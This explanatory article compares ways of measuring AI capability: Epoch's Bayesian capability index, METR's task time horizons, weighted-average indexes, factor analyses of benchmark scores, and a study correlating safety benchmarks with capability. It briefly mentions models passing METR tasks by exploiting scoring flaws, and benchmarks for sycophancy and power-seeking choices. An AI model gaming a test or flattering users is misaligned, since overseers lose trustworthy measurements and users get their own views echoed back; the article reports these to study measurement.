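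Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, none released before 2023. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from leaderboards that others maintain, and relies on developers' own reports for 14, most of them older tests. Where a model has results at several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, the index uses the highest score. Epoch does this to capture the upper end of what a model can do, but it slightly favours models that people have tried in many configurations.

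Two corrections come before the fit. The first rescales scores so that blind guessing counts as 0%, which turns 70% on a four-option test into 60%. The second allows for known errors in the benchmark. Epoch found that 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 were faulty, so a raw score of 40% on that version becomes about 70%.

The fit itself is now Bayesian. Least squares returns one best value for each unknown, while a Bayesian fit returns a probability distribution, meaning a range of values with a weight for each. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the ingredients. Before seeing any data, the fit treats all capabilities and difficulties within a very wide range as equally likely. It then assumes that each real score scatters around the expected score according to a beta distribution, a family of curves that lives between 0 and 1 and so never allows a score below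 0% or above 100%. The amount of scatter is

standard deviation = 2 × s × √(μ × (1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's own noise level, which the fit learns. If s is 10 points, the scatter is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A miss of 5 points is ordinary in the middle of the range and surprising near the top. Least squares would have treated the two misses alike.

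A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores, after the corrections, lie between 10% and 90%. Four scores of 99% would show that the model's ability is above the level of four easy tests, but not how far above. Once a model qualifies, its other scores count too.

Epoch then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. These two scores have no margin of error because every other model is scored relative to them. The scores look like IQs but aren't based on any human population. Ho and colleagues place the same two models 0.84 units apart on their own scale, so one of their units is very roughly 24 ECI points.

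### What a slope does to a benchmark's useful life

WeirdML tests whether a model can write code for unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles with coloured grids. They have the same difficulty on the ECI scale, 145.4, but different slopes. Epoch AI gives these expected scores:

| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
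| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% raises its log-odds from −1.39 to 1.39, a gain of 2.77. Dividing this gain by the benchmark's slope gives the number of ECI points needed, which is about 35 for WeirdML (2.77 / 0.08) and about 13 for ARC-AGI (2.77 / 0.21). If the best models gain 14 points a year, as they have recently, their scores would rise from 20% to 80% in about a year on ARC-AGI and about two and a half years on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is better for comparing two models near 145 ECI, and WeirdML is more useful for following progress over time.

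An ECI value can be turned back into benchmark scores in the same way. In Epoch AI's data, a medium-effort version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 got 78% on the OTIS Mock AIME competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath.

### The scores so far

The table shows some of the record-setting models from an Epoch AI list that runs to at least early August 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
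|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151–155 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159–165 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159–166 |

Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro is much smaller than the uncertainty in either model's score. The intervals are also wider for models further from the anchors. LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023, has an ECI of 96 with an interval of 86 to 103.

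The record score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for the best models that don't reason at length before answering. The growth rate in the Rosetta Stone paper converts to about 13 points a year. The actual rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 was about 15, with a range of 11 to 19 from the uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone, so the paper's trend continued over the following year.

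### Indexes for single fields

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only the scores from that field. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160, and less well elsewhere. To be included in a field's index, a model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field.

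Epoch's indexes for separate fields cannot show that AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming. Epoch rescales each index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which fixes the gain between them at 20 points in every field. The indexes can still show that one company's models have gone from below their general level in a field to above it, or that a single model has jumped.

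The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch built the Cyber ECI differently, adding 34 more and refitting everything with the older least-squares method. As a result, some systems, such as an early preview of Claude Mythos, have a Cyber ECI but no general one.

### Averaging the scores instead

The simpler alternative is a weighted average. The best-known example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and describes the index as a composite of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The index combined ten tests in June 2026, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's November launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra used version 5.0.1 of the index, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

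An average is easy to compute and explain, but its level depends on which tests are in it. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 and GPT-5.6 Sol 61. Eight days later, it gave the same Claude model 53 and, going by the lead it reported for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol 47. The drop almost certainly came from a change in the tests or their weights, and the gap between the two models barely moved, from 5 points to 6. But anyone who compared a September model's score with one from August without checking the version would have seen a sharp decline. When Epoch adds a hard benchmark, its fit estimates the benchmark's difficulty and leaves the models' scores roughly unchanged.

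The two methods also treat awkward scores differently.

Averages are comparable only when every model takes every test, so Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, which costs money and limits how far back its index can go. The ECI allows for missing scores, as long as whether a score is missing doesn't depend on how high it would have been.

In an average, saturated tests keep their full weight until someone removes them, so a rise from 97% to 98% on an old test counts as much as a rise from 50% to 51% on a new one. In the ECI, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the first rise corresponds to about 4 points of capability and the second to 0.4.

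Cherry-picking is a bigger threat to the ECI. A developer that runs eight benchmarks and publishes the best four raises its model's estimate, because the fit can't account for the other four. Epoch AI acknowledges this but replies that its own tests and the independent leaderboards report results whether they are flattering or not. That reply is fairly strong for recent models, which those sources cover well, but weaker for models from 2023, whose results come more from developers' reports. Artificial Analysis has less of this problem because it runs the tests itself, but testing has its own complications. On about 8% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5's safety filter passed the question to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers, so the published score combines the two models' results.

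Despite these differences, both indexes put Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at the top, within two points of each other. Fable 5 leads on the ECI and Opus 5 leads on the September version of the average, which is another reason not to read much into the order of models with such close scores.

### Objections to the stitched scale

Ho and colleagues point out a flaw in their method. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and enters both, it gets about twice the weight, although the split adds no information. Suppose a model's score on one benchmark suggests an ECI of 150 and its score on another suggests 140, and the two are equally informative. The estimate is about 145, but splitting the first benchmark in two raises it to nearly 147. This happens because the fit treats related scores as independent evidence, the same problem that arises with ten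 questions on one reading passage. The method can also give a test with 100 items as much weight as MMLU, which has about 16,000.

The weights in the index depend partly on how test designers package their questions, because many benchmarks come in parts and versions. The ECI, for example, counts FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 as separate benchmarks and includes two versions of ARC-AGI. In one such case, Epoch AI counts only the newer version of a FrontierMath benchmark when a model has taken both. Fitting individual answers would fully solve the problem, but Ho and colleagues say they used averages because individual answers are unavailable for many benchmarks. The growth rate stays stable when benchmarks are dropped at random, which suggests that the effect on the overall trend is small, though it could be larger for a specialised model.

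Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where slope and difficulty are hard to tell apart. For example, a score of 2% is a log-odds of −3.9, which puts the benchmark 39 ECI points above the model if the slope is 0.1 but only about 19 points above if it is 0.2. Until some models reach the middle of the curve, we can't tell which slope is right. So it would be unwise to use a new benchmark's estimated difficulty to forecast when AI will solve it.

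The most common objection is that developers train for the tests. Ho and colleagues tried to measure this effect by comparing two groups of benchmarks, all from 2024 or later. They called a benchmark "optimised-for" if any of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. They then estimated the models' capabilities separately from 9 optimised-for benchmarks and 10 others. The estimates from the optimised-for group were 0.12 units higher, or a little over two months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the difference may be chance.

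The test is weak because, with 19 benchmarks, it could miss a real effect of moderate size, and publishing a score is only a loose sign that a developer trained for that benchmark. Developers might also improve on benchmarks they don't report by training on similar material. Epoch AI accepts that the index can overestimate models whose makers optimise for benchmarks, and sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If so, those models are further behind the best proprietary ones than their ECIs indicate.

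## Can human working time serve as the unit?

An ECI score of 150 locates a model only in relation to other models and benchmarks. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, instead ties its scale to the time skilled people need for a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

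### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method, which uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic test of success.

1. **Time people.** METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
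2. **Run the model.** Each model attempts every task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which it passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
3. **Fit a curve.** For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of task length.
4. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

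The curve has the formula

P(success) = σ(α × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

where σ is the logistic curve, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and α is the steepness.

METR originally gave GPT-5, for example, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). An 80% chance is a log-odds of 1.39, and the natural logarithm of 137 / 25 is 1.70, so α is 1.39 / 1.70, or about 0.82. The formula then gives GPT-5's predicted chance of success on a task of any length.

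| Task length | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

These are averages over many tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Item response theory with a stopwatch

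METR's formula is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty. But the difficulty comes from timing people on the tasks, so the fit estimates only *h* and α for each model. Adding stronger models to the sample therefore doesn't change the older models' horizons, though it would change their scores on a scale that sets the sample's average ability to zero.

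METR also fits a slope for each AI model, whereas the usual two-parameter model fits one for each item. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI models and found that a single shared slope predicted held-out results better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope of 0.82, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.76 on every task, regardless of length.

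When each model's curve has its own slope, a model can do better on some tasks, no worse on any, and still get a shorter time horizon. For example, if you edit the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 solves all the short tasks it failed, its 50% horizon falls by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

### The horizons so far

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The table gives some of those results (METR, 2026), plus a later figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026).

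| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 720 | about 300–3,960 |

Each model's horizon depends a good deal on the tasks. With the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. METR also corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, and its later figure for Opus 4.5 is 293 minutes.

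The doubling time depends on the starting date as well as the suite.

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the top row agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the other rows, growth is faster on the new suite. METR attributes this to a slightly different mix of difficulties among the added tasks, and considers the new suite an improvement.

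### The ceiling in 2026

To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by 2026 it had few left. The enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the others. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the interval for its horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, said it was no exaggeration to call the measurement "extremely noisy."

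In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists as "at least 16 hours". METR also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite of 228 tasks. The suite can therefore show that two models are both above 16 hours, but not which is ahead.

METR responded on 20 November with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Progress on tasks with automatic scoring is still exponential.

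The update also includes work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks can raise the ceiling for work that a program can check, but they don't help with work that has no clear line between success and failure. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

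### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model can work on its own. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

The two hours are also how long the work would take a newcomer, such as a new hire or a freelancer, since METR's tasks come without the background that people bring to their own projects. Task length also refers to a single coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

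Horizons differ greatly between fields, so a horizon of "two hours" means little without the kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. The horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while those for computer tasks that rely on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter.

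METR also rejects the inference that an eight-hour horizon would let AI take over all jobs, because most jobs involve dealing with other people and goals that no program can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the people METR timed are a small and biased sample. Much of the complaint about realism comes from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks rarely limit resources, rarely penalize mistakes and never involve working with other agents. These differences are a good reason not to read an hour on the chart as an hour of somebody's job, but they don't show that the trend on these tasks is wrong.

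A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that takes a lot of effort to check. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, perhaps 300 varied ones in each range of lengths, and nearly flawless scoring. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length.

### Whose time?

How long a task takes depends on who does it. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the people it hired when both did tasks from METR's own code.

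If everyone METR timed had been twice as fast, every task length would halve. The fitted curves would keep their shape, every horizon would halve too, and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this kind of error by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less firm:

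- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%.

ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test one possible bias in the trend. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than if the people who did the easy ones had done them. Recent measured horizons would then be too low and the measured growth too slow. The long tasks with estimated times could also bias the trend, in an unknown direction.

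### Converting index points into time

Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability scale could predict METR's horizons. They took the models that appear in both datasets, used about 60% of them to fit a line from capability *C* to the logarithm of the horizon, and checked it on the remaining 40%. The result was

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with a *C* of 2.65, the exponent is 9.78 − 4.58 = 5.20, and e^5.20 is about 180 minutes. This is between METR's two estimates, 138 minutes with the old suite and 214 with the new one. For the March 2023 GPT-4, with a *C* of 1.60, the conversion gives just under 4 minutes.

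The fit had an R² of 0.85. Ho and colleagues also tried to predict horizons from one benchmark at a time. Of their 38 benchmarks, 18 shared enough models with METR's data to do this, and the median R² for those was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get with so few. The combined scale predicts horizons better than a typical single benchmark, which is some evidence that both scales track the same thing. The evidence would be stronger if the two methods had less in common, since both fit logistic curves to automatically scored tests.

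Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to ln 2 / 3.69 ≈ 0.19 units of capability, or very roughly 4.5 ECI points. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, gives a similar rule of thumb of about five ECI points for each doubling of the 80% horizon. With the index rising by 14 points a year, the horizon doubles nearly three times a year, or about once every four months.

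The conversion can also estimate horizons longer than METR's suite can measure. Claude Fable 5 is 12.5 ECI points above GPT-5, which would put its 50% horizon at around 20 hours. That figure deserves little confidence, because an error of 0.1 in *C*, about 2.4 ECI points, changes it by 45%, and nobody had reliable horizons of that length to check the line against. Longer extrapolations are less reliable still. Ho and colleagues convert their forecast for October 2028 into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be 168-hour weeks, since 17 working weeks wouldn't fit their formula, so the forecast would be more than a year of full-time work.

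The November essay compares such estimates with data from inside AI companies. It estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes in Google's internal work and 16 minutes in OpenAI's, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. The estimates from the index are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of this gap is expected, because staff who know a project work faster than METR's newcomers. If they are about ten times faster, a factor of three or four remains. Messier work could plausibly account for that, since METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged results as a whole instead of by automatic tests. But the essay finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trend, and a fixed conversion factor between METR's hours and office hours would not correct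 for that difference.

### Hours of work or amounts of ability?

Time is an attractive unit because it has a true zero, can be understood without a reference model, and covers a range from seconds to many hours, over which a percentage score would saturate. It also connects to labour, which employers buy by the hour.

The main objection is that the time people need may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. Suppose a task that is one step harder takes the same person ten times as long. A model that can handle tasks one step harder each year would then go from a time horizon of one hour to ten hours and then a hundred. Its horizon would grow exponentially even though its ability improved by the same step every year.

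Research on people supports the premise. The times people take on tasks ranging from simple reactions to untimed online tests roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. A common statistical model treats the log of a person's time as the task's difficulty minus the person's ability, so a more able person is faster by the same factor on every task. METR's timings vary between people in much the same way. METR's horizons are also close to an exponential function of the plain percentage of tasks solved, doubling with about every 6 percentage points, so steady gains in the percentage appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

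Treating hours as a direct measure of ability also has strange consequences. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so this one version step would count for more than all earlier progress in AI. The interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, but measurement noise can't be the whole explanation, because the step from Opus 4.1 (114 minutes) to Opus 4.5 (289 minutes) in METR's original suite has the same property. With the 80% horizon the effect is smaller, but the step to Opus 4.6 is still about 40% as large as everything before it. Measured in doublings, the gain from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is 1.3 and the gain from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 is about 6.4, which is much closer to how people describe these models.

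Defenders can reply that the growth is a finding and not an effect of the formula, but that wouldn't show how ability relates to hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizon estimates don't use release dates, and they don't dispute the exponential trend. METR also found that an exponential fitted its data to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. A better reply is that hours are the right unit for measuring something else, the size of the paid work a model can take on. Even there, doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work a company can automate, because somebody still has to write the request, check the result and fix the failures, which tend to be more complicated on longer tasks.

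Counting doublings instead of hours doesn't give equal steps either. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line between log human time and difficulty for AI with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of 3 and 30 minutes are therefore almost equally hard for AI models, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes far less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

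## Do AI models have one general ability or several?

The Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon each describe a model with one number, which only makes sense if the same models tend to lead on many kinds of task. Psychologists have debated whether people have one general ability or several since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in unrelated ones. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explained the pattern.

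The positive correlations are among the best-replicated findings in psychology, but their cause is disputed. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is a statistical summary of the correlations and usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Psychological g is a real capacity that causes the correlations.

Test scores can correlate even if there is no general ability. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small, unrelated processes, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. Suppose there are 100 processes and each test uses 60 at random. Two tests then share 36 on average, so their scores correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Another explanation, mutualism, is that abilities start out separate and help each other grow.

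### How factor analysis works

Take three imaginary benchmarks and suppose that, across a group of models, their scores correlate as follows: maths with coding 0.72, maths with general knowledge 0.63, and coding with general knowledge 0.56. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise in exact step, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise together. Factor analysis assumes that a hidden factor contributes to every score:

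standardised score = loading × factor + a part specific to the benchmark

Standardised scores are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for maths, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for knowledge reproduce all three correlations, which are 0.72 for maths and coding (0.9 × 0.8), 0.63 for maths and knowledge (0.9 × 0.7) and 0.56 for coding and knowledge (0.8 × 0.7).

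| Benchmark | Loading | Share of its variance that the factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.9 | 81% |
| Coding | 0.8 | 64% |
| Knowledge | 0.7 | 49% |

A loading is the correlation between a benchmark and the factor, and its square is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains. The average of the three shares, 65%, is the "variance explained" that studies report.

Principal component analysis instead finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. Here the weights are about 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, and the sum captures 76% of the variance. This share is higher than 65% because the component also includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark. Even with three unrelated benchmarks, the first component would capture at least a third of the variance. Percentages from different methods, or from different numbers of benchmarks, are therefore only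 roughly comparable.

The perfect fit in this example is not evidence for a single factor, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Six benchmarks have 15 correlations but only six loadings, so a one-factor model can fail to fit them. Researchers often choose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those found in random data with the same number of rows and columns.

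### The first studies of language models

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, and 88 from GLUE, an older leaderboard. One factor explained 85% of the variance in scores on each leaderboard. The factor was also very stable, with versions extracted from two random sets of ten tests, none in common, correlating at 0.99.

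This stability is less impressive than it sounds, because all but three of the leaderboard's tests were subjects from a single exam, MMLU. Ilić also dropped every subject on which more than a fifth of the models scored below 26%, about the level of blind guessing, which removed noise but narrowed the set of tests.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*) analysed 29 models on 27 HELM tasks and found three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variance. The result differs from Ilić's partly because HELM includes several tests of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and these make up almost all of the language-modelling factor. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling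 (−0.50), which is hard to explain with one ability. But 29 models are very few for a three-factor analysis, and Burnell and colleagues call the fit "somewhat poor".

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to fit a structure from human intelligence research, with four broad abilities under a general one, to the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. That structure gave impossible results, including negative variances. The structure that fitted had a general factor, which explained 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for reading and general knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

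Part of that gap comes from measurement. The AI tests had a median of 300 questions and models don't get tired, so chance affects their scores less. The average correlation among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer was 0.63. Ilić and Gignac also acknowledge that their tests were narrower than a human test battery, with nothing on spatial ability, so they declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence.

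### What newer data add

Later studies still find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. It treats this result partly as a flaw in current testing, since many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing. In the WILD data, Krumdick and colleagues found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, although two more factors were larger than random data would produce.

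The first principal component explains a smaller share of the variance in the more varied data behind the ECI, which include agent tasks, games and vision. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half. All the large weights in this component are positive, so doing better on any of those benchmarks raises a model's score on it. The second component has positive weights on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on vision tests and the hardest maths problems. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

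The second component is only borderline significant, and the analysis filled in missing scores using those of similar models. It is still consistent with the prediction errors that Ho and colleagues found for Claude models on coding and image tests. The two analyses use overlapping data, so they aren't independent evidence, but the pattern also matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

In the largest study, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the answers of more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They preferred one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. Its average error on held-out answers was 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a general factor alone, so the extra factors improved prediction only slightly. Some flexible structures also fitted well after the researchers randomly shuffled items between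 benchmarks. The extra factors therefore don't correspond neatly to the skills the benchmarks are named after.

The general factor rose steadily with the number of parameters, but the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, did not. Models set up for chat-style instructions scored 1.8 units higher on the IFEval factor (one unit is roughly a standard deviation). They also scored about one unit lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests looser reasoning about stories. That second estimate was much less stable, but if the trade-off is real, the same kind of training improves one ability and weakens another.

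After the analysis adjusted for model size, the kind of tuning and who had submitted each model, only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1% on the general factor. About 90% of those models stayed in the top 10%. A leaderboard can therefore rank models well in broad terms without reliably identifying the best one.

### Why correlation does not show a single ability

Pooling models from different years can produce a high correlation between unrelated skills. Suppose that average scores on two benchmarks are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in four successive years. Within each year, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the two scores are uncorrelated. Across all four years, the scores still correlate at about 0.95.

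Krakauer tested how much of the general factor comes from this effect. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance, and 77% after subtracting each benchmark's trend over time. So release dates account for some of the general factor, but not most of it. Model size could still explain the rest, since companies release small and large models at the same time. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* treats the main factor as largely a stand-in for size.

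Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers specialise, explaining 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 but 77% among those released in the following six months. Each figure comes from seven models, so the fall may be due to chance. The figure for reasoning models, 64% on four benchmarks, comes from only four models, and Krakauer says the data can't confirm a second factor.

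Krakauer's evidence that gains in one skill come at the expense of another is also weaker than it looks. After Krakauer removed the general factor, the 10 correlations between the five benchmarks averaged −0.24, and 7 were negative. But with five benchmarks, removing a component with nearly equal weights produces an average correlation of about −0.25 by itself. It makes what is left of each model's five scores add up to about zero, so a model that is above average on one benchmark has to be below average on others.

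Shared training data are harder to rule out as a reason that scores rise together. Most language models are trained on largely the same internet text, so a model trained on more of it gets better at history, medicine and programming at once. This is close to Thomson's theory, with pieces of training text in place of mental processes. Developers also tune their models for the same well-known benchmarks, which would raise those scores together even if each gain needed separate work.

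The choice of models matters too. Many models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models, so 4,000 entries provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, which would rank similarly on almost any benchmark. If a benchmark covers only one year of models, its rankings can differ more from those on other benchmarks.

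Epoch's Claudiness essay describes two worlds in which models would get much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want models that can do many things. The difference matters for forecasting because progress on tested tasks should carry over to tasks that nobody has trained for in the deep world, while each new skill needs its own data and investment in the contingent world.

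More correlations between test scores won't settle whether models have one general ability or several. A better experiment would train a model on one skill and measure whether others improve, or test it on something unusual that is absent from its training data. The second option is difficult because outsiders rarely know what the training data contain. Instruction training is evidence against the view that models have only one general ability, since developers can evidently use it to change some abilities without the rest. It doesn't show that the abilities are wholly separate, and the truth is probably somewhere in between.

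### Do safety benchmarks measure something else?

If capability scores move together, a safety benchmark may be measuring the same thing under another name. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this in three steps:

1. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and took the first principal component, which explained 71% of the variance.
2. They gave each model a capability score, its weighted sum on that component.
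3. They computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, after arranging every safety score so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
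| CrowS-Pairs | stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | stereotypes when evidence is missing | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

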